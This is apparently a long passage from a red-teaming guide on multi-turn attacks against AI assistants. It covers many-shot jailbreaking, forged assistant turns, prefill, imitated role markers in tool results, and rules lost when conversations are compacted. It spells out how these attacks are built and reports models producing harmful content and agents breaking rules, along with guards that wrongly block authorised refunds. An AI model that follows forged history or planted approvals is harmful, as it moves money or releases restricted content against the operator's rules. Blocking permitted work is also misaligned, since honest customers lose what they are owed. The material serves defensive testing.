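Many products place a filter in front of the model to block harmful messages. If the filter reads only the current message $q_t$, it must treat that message the same way in every conversation. In the shop example, the attacker ends by asking the assistant to go ahead with the refund. A customer whose refund has already been approved by staff might send the same words, so the filter must block both messages or neither.

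*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk scores of individual messages is inherently insufficient for detecting gradual escalation. If each message looks harmless, its score is close to zero, and so is the average. A filter needs to assess how the messages relate to each other.

Cumulative scores make little difference when individual messages are already suspicious. In a test of *HRGuard* (2026), a defence against manipulation of relationships, per-message and cumulative scores triggered almost identically because the attackers' individual messages scored well above the limit. An assessor who tests a conversation filter with such messages will not learn whether it can recognise escalation.

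Kumarappan and Mujoo propose the opposite approach, pretext stripping, in which the safety system judges the final request again *without* its history. This suits their attacks, where the last message is openly harmful and the earlier ones make it seem legitimate. GPT-4o Mini rarely complied with the illegal requests when they were sent alone. Pretext stripping would do little against a Crescendo message that asks for a paragraph using "it", where "it" refers to something in an earlier message. To stop both kinds of attack, a product has to judge the last message both alone and in context.

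A filter on the reply is more likely to catch an attack when the harm is in the text. The refund attack may end with an ordinary confirmation that the money is on its way, so a filter for it also has to check the payment and the approval record.

### Filters that read the whole conversation

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced TurnGate, a separate model that reads the conversation and each proposed reply, then passes or blocks the reply before the user receives it. It aims to block the first reply that, combined with everything before it, would give the user enough to cause harm. Blocking earlier would interrupt people with legitimate questions, and by any later turn the user would already have enough to cause harm.

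*THRD* (2026) describes a defence in which one part reads the conversation for signs of harmful intent and another evaluates the reply after the user has received it. The second part's verdict therefore affects only the next turn. This delayed check can work when an attacker needs several more replies to reach the goal. In the shop, it would flag the refund after the tool had paid it.

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) presents a moderator that warns the main model when the conversation seems to hide a harmful aim. It reduces the attack success rate by 51.2% while keeping capability comparable. But a filter that blocked every conversation would also stop every attack, so a high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

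The balance between the two depends on a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Wei and colleagues trained several versions of TurnGate that differed in how many later turns counted towards the reward for each decision. At the original threshold of 0.5, versions that counted more turns generally did better. The difference almost disappeared after they used separate data to choose a suitable threshold for each version. A difference in performance between two filters at their default settings may therefore come mainly from the choice of threshold.

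*TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that use tools, measures the effect of false alarms. It ran two guards, which block tool calls rather than messages, on 1,242 harmless episodes each. Tool-Guard intervened in 2.6% of episodes and never blocked an authorised call. Policy-Guard intervened in 24.7%. It delayed 175 authorised calls until the assistant completed a missing step, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. It never approved another 147 authorised calls, which came from 101 episodes (8.1% of the total), and 100 of those episodes failed.

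If a similar guard had the same effect on the shop's assistant, and the assistant had 10,000 honest conversations a day, customers in about 800 of them would be unable to get something they were entitled to. Attackers might start only a handful of conversations that day, so even if the guard stopped all of them, most of the people it stopped would be honest customers.

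## Many-shot prompts and very long contexts

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes both sides of a long conversation in advance and sends the whole text at once, rather than escalating gradually and waiting for the assistant's replies. Each invented exchange, called a "shot", is an example of an assistant granting an improper request. The attacker's real request comes at the end.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used a model without harmlessness training to write hundreds of harmful question-and-answer pairs. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real question and sent everything as a single query. A customer of the shop could paste in 200 short chats in which "the assistant" pays large refunds without approval, and then ask for the $180.

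The attack never worked against Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

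### Why examples change the answer

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without retraining. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Anil and colleagues think many-shot jailbreaking relies on it. The examples establish a pattern of compliance, and the model continues it.

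The researchers' evidence is indirect. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, shows that performance on harmless tasks improves with more examples along curves of the same shape as the attack's success. The topics of the examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer questions about deception, but a mix of topics that excluded deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself.

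Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked inside two small models. They recorded each model's internal representation of one harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. The representation moved step by step from the region of harmful prompts towards the region of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples:

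$$Z_N(x) = Z(x;\ \theta - \eta\,\bar{g}_N), \qquad \bar{g}_N = \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

$Z(x;\theta)$ is the representation of the request $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and $Z_N(x)$ is the representation after the model has read $N$ examples. Each $g_i$ is the direction of weight change that would raise the training error on example $i$ fastest, $\bar{g}_N$ is the average of these directions, and $\eta$ is the step size. The equation therefore treats reading the examples as one small training step on them.

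Chen and colleagues call this a proof, but they assume the equation instead of deriving it. The sum is also divided by $N$, so the step does not grow as the attacker adds examples unless $\eta$ grows too. As written, the equation doesn't explain why more examples work better.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the likelihood of a harmful answer follows a simple formula:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

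The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, averaged over many questions. It is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how fast the value falls as the number of examples $n$ grows, and $K$ is the floor the value approaches. If $K$ is zero, plotting the left side against $n$ on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$.

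To see the effect, take the invented values $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$ for a one-word answer:

| Examples ($n$) | $8n^{-0.5}$ | Typical probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Every fourfold increase in examples halves the value in the middle column. A tester who tried the one-example version 100 times would probably see no successes and could easily conclude that the model was safe. Anil and colleagues measured log-probabilities partly because these show a change even when successes are very rare. Most chat products don't reveal log-probabilities, so a product tester has to count successes. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because the formula describes particular answers and a judge may accept many different answers as successes.

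### What defences change

In the invented example, an attacker needs 64 examples to reach a typical probability of 37%. A defence that doubles $C$ raises the number of examples needed to 256, which still fits in a large context window. Halving $\alpha$ instead raises it to 4,096. Raising $K$ to 3 keeps the typical probability below 5% however many examples the attacker adds.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged. They got the same result when they trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, paired with harmless replies. An attacker can also lower the intercept again by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

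Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope, using two measures. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including long attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also assumed that the product strips genuine role markers from user text, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. Each measure worked in most tests, and fine-tuning often eliminated the slope. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

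The test covered only one small model, and the attacks had to fit in 8,192 tokens. On one of the four datasets, adding examples still made the attack somewhat stronger after fine-tuning, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that it would succeed with about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit in those models' context.

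Defences can also add text to the prompt, and the position of that text strongly affects how well they work. Anil and colleagues placed examples of refusals before a 205-example attack, which lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warnings both before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. Chen and colleagues tested a single refusal example in different positions against an attack that succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence. The success rate was 58.0% with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final request.

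System instructions usually sit at the start of the context. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that a defence in the system prompt weakened as harmless padding grew, until the model did worse than an undefended model with the same padding. The shop's refund rule also sits at the start, so it could weaken in the same way.

### One request is enough

Many-shot jailbreaking does not need a stateful product, because the attacker's message contains an imitation conversation history. A harness that sends single requests can send this attack, just as it can send a real multi-turn attack written out in one prompt. It usually misses many-shot attacks because its test cases are short and contain no dialogue. Cost is one reason to keep them short, since 200 attempts of 70,000 tokens each add up to 14 million input tokens.

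Anil and colleagues note that the plain version of the attack needs API access, which lets the caller put invented turns in the history, so a product may limit who can send it. But replacing "user" and "assistant" with "Question" and "Answer" changed only the intercept, and if anything made the attack stronger. A customer can type those words into any chat window that accepts a long enough message.

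### Is it the examples or the length?

A prompt with 256 examples is also very long, and length alone may weaken a model's refusals. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by placing up to 128,000 tokens of different material before a harmful request. Harmless questions and answers worked as well as harmful ones on the Llama and Qwen models they tested, and often better on Llama. Meaningless placeholder text and one exchange repeated hundreds of times also worked on Llama. When they fit 128, 512 or 2,048 examples into the same length, the length mattered more than the number of examples.

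However, most of these tests also put a hostile instruction at the top of the prompt. With a safe instruction, the models largely resisted until the context was nearly full. The results therefore show that long filler can strengthen another attack, but they are weaker evidence that filler is enough by itself. They also conflict with the finding that examples about discrimination failed against Claude 2.0, since length alone should have made those work too. How much length matters compared with the content of the examples probably differs between models.

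With the hostile instruction, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A tester who tries only the longest prompt would miss the first peak.

In real conversations, length and content also change together. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by depth 11. By then the conversations were longer and contained earlier hostile requests and partial concessions. The paper does not claim that accumulated context was the only cause.

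### Whether newer models still show the effect

Many-shot attacks have become much less effective against large commercial models. With 256 examples, Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and the rates still rose as they added examples. The success rate was about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Escalation attacks remained far more effective. On the same requests, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o 46.0% of the time and X-Teaming 89.3%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and it is unknown whether the results hold for models released in 2026.

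Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Adversa AI, a security company, reports that a related attack, which hides a harmful request in a pattern-completion task with a few examples, succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.4 and never on GPT-5. Although the figure comes from a vendor, it is a reason to repeat such tests whenever the model changes.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on harmful requests hidden in the text of books. In one version, the full request appeared in a single place. In the others, the researchers split it into two to four incomplete fragments, which the model had to combine. The final question was always neutral and asked for the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. The table gives the share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful request, averaged over the three ways of splitting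 it.

| Model | Whole request, no filler | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no filler | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

For most models, longer contexts reduced safety only slightly when the request was explicit, though Gemini 3 Flash was a clear exception. Splitting the request into fragments reduced safety more than adding filler did. More reasoning before the answer helped. With 64,000 tokens of context, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses to fragmented requests rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort.

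Long contexts can also make a model refuse more. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, by giving them up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract puts the drop at about 10%, but the main text puts it at half the original level. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

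The rise for GPT-4.1-nano is limited evidence of safety, because its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero. A low attack success rate at 200,000 tokens may therefore only mean that the agent can no longer complete tasks of any kind, harmful or not.

### Designing a test for long prompts

A test for the shop should compare the same $180 request after different kinds of text. Apart from the first case, all of these should have the same number of tokens:

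| Text that accompanies the request | What the case measures |
|---|---|
| None | The ordinary single-request result |
| Ordinary prose | The effect of length |
| 200 harmless chats | The added effect of a dialogue in which the assistant always answers |
| 200 chats with unapproved refunds | The full attack |
| 20 of those refund chats, plus prose | The effect of fewer examples at the same length |

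The prose case controls for length. If the refund goes through in 2% of runs with no added text, 12% after prose and 30% after the refund chats, length may account for 10 of the 28 extra percentage points. Without this control, the tester would attribute all 28 to the examples and might build a filter for invented dialogues, which would not stop a customer who pasted in long prose.

The tester should then repeat the comparison at several lengths, up to the product's maximum, and check how much of the text reached the model. The tester should also vary the request's position separately, placing it before, within and after the added text. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, performance fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. The kind of padding also mattered, so testing with one type of prose isn't enough.

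Each long text also needs a run with a permitted request, such as a $60 refund, to check that the model can still follow the text. In a similar check by Fu and colleagues, GPT-oss-20b correctly combined harmless fragments in 100% of the hardest cases at 64,000 tokens, but only 40% of its responses to the harmful versions were safe. Confusion was therefore not the main reason for the unsafe answers.

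The judge can fail on long inputs too. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content they caught fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the unsafe content filled the same space instead, the classifiers still caught about two thirds, so most of the loss came from dilution. A harness that passes the entire prompt to such a classifier may record successful attacks as failures. For the shop, the judge needs only the final request, the reply, the payment and the approval record.

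## Client-supplied history and forged assistant turns

Many-shot attacks use dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges, but a single one can be enough if the product presents it to the model as part of the real conversation. This can happen when the product accepts the conversation history from the client (the customer's browser or app) and passes it to the model without checking it. A forged assistant turn is a message in that history labelled as the model's reply, although the model never wrote it.

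*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined plugins that website owners install to add a chat window. Fourteen of the plugins send the visitor's messages by POST request. Eight of those 14, used on 8,000 websites, have the browser send the full conversation history and never check whether it is genuine. Seven of the eight also accept forged system messages, which normally contain the website owner's instructions.

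### The Context Compliance Attack

In March 2025, Microsoft described a simple way to exploit this flaw, the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker starts with a question about a sensitive topic and adds a forged assistant reply. The reply comments briefly on the topic, expresses willingness to go further, and ends with a yes-or-no question that offers the material the attacker wants. The attacker then answers yes. This last user message is harmless by itself, and the offer appears to have come from the model.

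According to Microsoft, the model treats the exchange as real and gives the reply that fits it. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compared a direct request, an invented conversation flattened into one user message, and the same conversation laid out as alternating user and assistant turns. The flattened version succeeded far more often than the direct request, at 73.5% on the looser of two measures and 29.0% on the stricter one. The version with separate turns did better still. Much of the effect therefore comes from the text, but the assistant label adds to it.

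Microsoft tried the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, such as writing ransomware or a phone scam. Sixteen models produced restricted content for at least some tasks. The attack worked on Llama 3.1 8B for all 11 tasks and on OpenAI's o1 for six, but it never worked on the two Llama 2 models. Microsoft counted a task as a success if any of five tries worked, so the success rate of a single try may be lower. The results also don't include a control in which the models received the requests directly. Some models might have written the requested fight scene or profane rant without the attack.

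Microsoft says ChatGPT and its own Copilot are not susceptible to forged assistant turns because they keep the conversation on their servers. The customer's browser cannot replace the server's copy of an earlier reply, but the customer can still type an invented conversation into a new message.

### Role markers inside ordinary text

Before a model reads a conversation, software joins the messages into one text and inserts markers to show where each role's message begins. The model learns what these markers mean but does not require an exact match, so imitations can work too. In their 2024 study of chat history tampering, Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only type into a chat window and knows nothing about the model's real markers. Their program uses a language model to propose templates of invented role names and separators, then keeps and varies the ones that work best.

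To score a template, the program uses a harmless memory test. It takes a real dialogue in which the assistant's last message is $m_1$, then sends a user message containing an invented dialogue whose last assistant message is $m_2$. It asks the target to repeat its own last reply and receives the answer $a$. Over $N$ such pairs, the response retrieval rate is

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a^i, m_2^i) > 0.5\right]\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[S(a^i, m_1^i) < 0.5\right]$$

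$S(a, m)$ is the share of the tokens in $m$ that also appear in $a$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate is the share of trials in which the model repeats the invented reply and not the real one.

With such templates, the best attacks obtained forbidden content 98% of the time from GPT-3.5, 97% from Llama 2 and 86% from Llama 3. These models are old, so the rates matter less than the finding that filtering out the genuine markers is not enough, because the search finds substitutes that look different. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) also reports that an attacker with only a chat box can use forged turns to imitate a replaced system prompt.

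The attacker does not need to be the person chatting. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) put forged role markers into the results that tools return to an agent. In the shop, the markers could be in a delivery note in an order record. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing tasks such as banking and travel booking, an ordinary hidden instruction succeeded 5.18% of the time on average across six models, compared with 32.05% when it was wrapped in the target model's own role markers. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the rate rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

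In this setting, the markers mattered more than the persuasion. Averaged over both benchmarks, an invented seven-turn dialogue succeeded 13.8% of the time as plain text and 45.6% with the markers. Models with clear markers tended to be affected most. On InjecAgent, the marked instruction raised the success rate from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose format has only a light separator.

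### Prefill: writing the start of the next reply

A forged turn falsifies what the model said earlier, while a prefill is text the caller writes as the start of the model's next reply. Anthropic explains that if the last message in the list has the assistant role, the model continues from its final word. Developers use prefills to get a fixed format, for example by starting the reply with the opening bracket of a data structure. An attacker instead starts it with words of agreement. Safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply, where a refusal would normally begin, so the model may continue past the point where it would have refused.

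This requires an API, or a product that forwards the client's whole message list, and the service behind it must accept an assistant message in last place. Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested this in 2026. He announced 11 models, but his table of results lists ten:

| Access route | Prefill accepted? | Success rate over 420 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Depends on the model | Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.7%, Claude 4 Sonnet 8.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked |
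| Microsoft Azure, through a proxy | Yes | GPT-4o 1.4%, GPT-4o-mini 0.5% |
| Self-hosted | Yes, by default | Qwen3-32B 3.3%, Gemma 3 4B 3.1%, Qwen3-30B-Instruct 0.7% |
| AWS Bedrock | No | DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B blocked |

Do also lists OpenAI's own API as blocking prefill, and Anthropic's as blocking it from Claude 4.6 onwards.

A blocked request never reaches the model, so it doesn't show how the model would respond. The successes are hard to attribute to prefill alone, because most came from variants that added an invented persona and a forged agreement, and Do reports no control without the prefill. Success rates can be much higher on small open models. Do cites an earlier study that reached 77% on Llama 3.1 8B with one added line.

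Callers can still forge assistant turns when prefill is blocked, because Anthropic's interface accepts earlier assistant messages from them as long as a user message comes last.

### Testing who owns the history

The assessor holds a short conversation through a proxy such as Burp Suite and reads the later requests. If a request contains only the new message and a conversation identifier, the server probably stores the history. If it contains the whole message history, the server may use it or ignore it. To find out, the assessor changes a harmless detail in an earlier assistant message, such as a delivery day from Tuesday to Friday, and asks which day the assistant named. If the answer is Friday, the edited message reached the model.

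For the refund test, the assessor starts from a real conversation in which the assistant said that the $180 needs staff approval. The customer's next message asks it to go ahead. The assessor sends that request in several versions:

| Version | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | The normal rate of wrong refunds |
| Customer's claim | The last user message claims that staff approved | Whether any claim is enough |
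| Forged turn | The earlier assistant message confirms the approval | The added effect of the assistant label |
| Forged tool result | An invented approval lookup appears in the history | Whether the model trusts a false record |

Each version should be run many times, starting each time with an order that hasn't been refunded, and the judge should check the payment record. If refunds are issued in 1 of 50 control runs, 3 of 50 with the customer's claim and 15 of 50 with the forged turn, the label probably accounts for most of the increase. The assessor should also log each request as it leaves the test software, because a framework may change it. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a framework that adds a user message when a model does not support prefill, so a prefill test on such a model would send a different request from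 the one the assessor wrote.

A forged tool result states a fact that the model may have no other way to check, and it contains no instruction for the model to reject. A forged tool *call* can be worse. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that if the history ends with a tool call, its Python software runs that call directly, without first calling the model, using arguments chosen by whoever wrote the call. NVD's *CVE-2026-65975*, published in July 2026, records a related flaw in Pydantic AI, another agent framework. The framework removed such calls from client-supplied history, but could miss one if a later message was empty and the framework dropped it. In the shop, an attacker could then set the refund amount without having to persuade the model. Tools marked as requiring approval did not run automatically this way.

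Some tools automate the basic test. Microsoft classes the version in its open-source toolkit PyRIT as single-turn because it sends only one prompt. A single-request harness can therefore deliver the attack if a tester writes the history into the test case, as with static transcripts. Promptfoo's *Context Compliance Attack Plugin* generates forged offers about subjects such as drugs and bombs. A shop's AI assistant could refuse all of these and still accept a forged refund approval, so the shop has to write its own test for that case.

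### When an editable history is a vulnerability

A developer who writes assistant messages through an API is using a documented feature, and someone who runs an open model already controls its entire input. Customers of a deployed product aren't meant to write assistant messages, but people disagree about how serious it is when they can edit the history of a product with few capabilities.

*Eurostar AI vulnerability* (Donald, 2025) describes an attack on the train operator's chatbot, which sent the full chat history from the browser with every message. A filter checked the latest message and signed it if it passed, but the server never verified the signatures of older messages. Donald left the last message empty, put his real request in an earlier one, and obtained the model's name and system prompt. He found no other customers' data and wrote that the issues were not "desperately serious".

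mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, replied that most of this was not a vulnerability. On this view, a finding needs a crossed security boundary and demonstrated harm, such as access to another customer's bookings or an unauthorised refund. Steering a public help chatbot that has no tools achieves neither.

That is a reasonable standard for severity, and the shop's assistant would meet it because the forged approval moves money. Other flaws in Pydantic AI meet it too. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026), web addresses in untrusted history could make the server contact internal systems and possibly expose cloud credentials. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3693* (2026), a client could refer to files in the application's storage, which the model provider then fetched with the server's credentials. An assessor who finds an editable history in a harmless chatbot should still report it, at low severity, because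 the next release may add a refund tool.

### What each fix leaves open

The most direct fix is to keep the history on the server and accept only new user text. Microsoft's *Security considerations* recommends that a trusted server between the customer and the agent build the message list and give customer text only the user role. This stops the client from editing the list or adding prefills. It does not stop imitated markers inside a user message or a tool result, and anyone who can write to the stored history can still forge it. The server must also check that the conversation belongs to the customer who supplies its identifier. Eurostar's chatbot accepted "1" and "hello" as conversation identifiers, although Donald did not test whether this exposed other people's chats.

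Signatures let the client keep the history while the server detects changes. Microsoft considers them easier to scale than storing every conversation. Signing each message separately is too weak, because an attacker could delete messages or bring in a genuine approval from another chat. Donald recommends tying the content, the filter's verdict and both identifiers together. One way to protect the order as well is to chain the turns:

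$$s_t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c,\ t,\ q_t,\ r_t,\ s_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathrm{MAC}_k$ computes a check value that nobody can produce without the server's secret key $k$, $c$ is the conversation identifier, and $s_{t-1}$ is the previous turn's value. Any edit breaks the chain from that point on. But a customer whom the assistant refused at turn 4 can still send back the genuine history up to turn 3, with its valid check value, and try again. Crescendo backs up in the same way. To prevent this, the server still has to keep a little state, namely the latest turn of each conversation.

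Anthropic's API has its own partial integrity check. For some accounts and models, it returns an error if a caller changes the messages before an earlier thinking block, which is an encrypted record of the model's reasoning. But it accepts the changed messages if the caller also removes the block.

Promptfoo also suggests comparing each claimed reply with what the product generated. This requires complete logs, and a product that has them could build the history from them instead. The comparison becomes harder once a summary includes a forged message, because the summary doesn't match any single logged reply.

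Models offer only limited protection against forged turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked whether someone had inserted text into its replies, recognised 9% to 35% of insertions that contradicted its preferences, with no false alarms.

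## Truncation, compaction and summaries of long conversations

Even when customers can't edit the conversation history, the product has to truncate or summarize it once it outgrows the context window. An assistant that refused the $180 refund at turn 3 may therefore answer turn 60 without that refusal in its input.

### How a product shortens the history

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for shortening a conversation into selection and generation. With selection, the software keeps some messages and drops the rest. Truncation, the simplest version, drops the oldest. With generation, a language model writes a replacement, usually a summary. In most products, "compaction" means generation, though many papers use the word for both.

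In a typical agent, the sequence runs like this:

1. The customer's message joins the history.
2. The software compares the length of the history with a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window.
3. If the history is too long, the software asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise it.
4. The summary replaces the older messages in the model's input.
5. The model replies or calls a tool. Each tool result joins the history, and the software checks the length again before the next call to the model.

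Because of step 5, compaction can happen in the middle of a turn. An assistant that looks up forty orders for one customer might read the refund policy before compaction and issue the refund after it.

The full transcript usually stays in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take at least 26 minutes. That is too slow and expensive to repeat for every message, so agents carry the summary forward. The next compaction then summarises the earlier summary, and a detail lost along the way rarely comes back.

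Agents differ in what they keep in the model's input. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the default in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) covers two Microsoft frameworks for building agents.

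| Agent or framework | What remains of the older conversation |
|---|---|
| OpenCode, by default | The system instructions, a summary and an instruction to continue |
| Claude Code | A summary, labelled as a user message |
| Codex, when it compacts locally | Some user messages, then a summary that is also labelled as a user message |
| AutoGen with a buffered context | Only the most recent messages |
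| Microsoft Agent Framework | The system messages, plus whatever the chosen method keeps |

Some agents also clear old tool results, leaving the tool's name and a placeholder where an order record used to be.

### Three separate failures

- **A rule is lost.** A staff member joins the shop's chat and tells the assistant not to refund the headphones until the customer returns them. The summary describes the order and the complaint but leaves out this instruction.
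- **Hostile content survives.** A delivery note in the order record contains a false refund approval, and the model copies it into the summary.
- **The source of a statement is erased.** The summary contains the words "refund approved", with nothing to show that they came from a delivery note and not from staff.

The last two failures often occur together, but a summary can repeat a false approval while correctly attributing it to the delivery note. A single-request test finds none of these failures, because its conversation never reaches the threshold.

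The shop's $100 limit is less likely to be lost than the staff member's instruction, because it is in the system instructions, which agents normally send again with every call. Chen put the same rules in different places and then compacted the conversation. Violations did not increase when the rule was in a preserved system message. They rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user message, 45 in a memory entry and 33 in a tool result.

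### How often a lost rule leads to a violation

Chen's benchmark has nine tasks. Each starts with a rule, continues with a long stretch of ordinary work and ends with a request that breaks the rule. Five rules are company policies that a model could not guess, such as a ban on purchases above $100. The other four forbid things that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so the main result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

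The quantity of interest is the increase in violations that compaction causes:

$$\Delta = v(M, [C(H); r]) - v(M, [H; r])$$

Here $v$ is the probability that model $M$ breaks the rule, $H$ is the history containing the rule, $C(H)$ is the compacted history, and $r$ is the final request, which is the same in both terms.

Chen ran every task three times on seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. The last row of the table combines two of the conditions.

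| Condition | All models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 47% | 33% and 63% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| After compaction | 30% | 0% and 59% |
| After compaction, with bulk text from an attacker | 26% | 0% and 48% |
| After compaction, with a planted instruction to omit the rule | 28% | 0% and 59% |
| After compaction, with the rule protected | 0% | 0% and 0% |

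Violations of the company policies rose by about 50 points, and violations of the other rules rose by 6. Violations of the $100 purchase limit rose by 43 points. Safety tests that use only obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

There is strong evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. For five of the models, a separate judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Chen then edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, which violated the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. The model also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not explain the failure at that size.

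In another test with the five company policies, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each cell shows the violation rate over 15 runs.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend on both the model that writes the summary and the model that acts, but more on the summary writer. The average violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summary writers and from 29% to 55% across acting models, so Chen's conclusion that the acting model doesn't matter is too strong. A shop that switches to a cheaper model for summaries needs to repeat its tests even if the assistant's main model stays the same.

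### Limits of the result

Each model had only 27 episodes per condition, so a model with no violations could still have a true rate of about 10%. A larger run on five models, with 54 episodes per condition, gave an average increase of 37 points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43), so the overall effect is more certain than the differences between models.

Chen also made the summaries deliberately short. When the limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A product with longer summaries should do better than the headline violation rate of 30%. But repeated compaction increases violations, which reached 78% after four rounds in a separate test.

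The deliberate attacks did not raise the pooled violation rate above that of ordinary compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate even fell under attack, from 19% to 0%. But the attacks did affect models that had few or no violations under ordinary compaction. The planted instruction raised GLM-5.1's rate from 0% to 22%, and bulk text raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 4% to 19%, or from one episode to five.

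Chen then tried several wordings of the planted instruction on three models and reported the most effective one for each. Claude's rate reached 65%, compared with 40% for a long hostile document with no such instruction. Using the same results to choose the best wording and to report its rate probably makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is.

### Why task scores can hide the loss

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding a program from its documentation. Triggering compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse at reproducing research papers when compaction came early.

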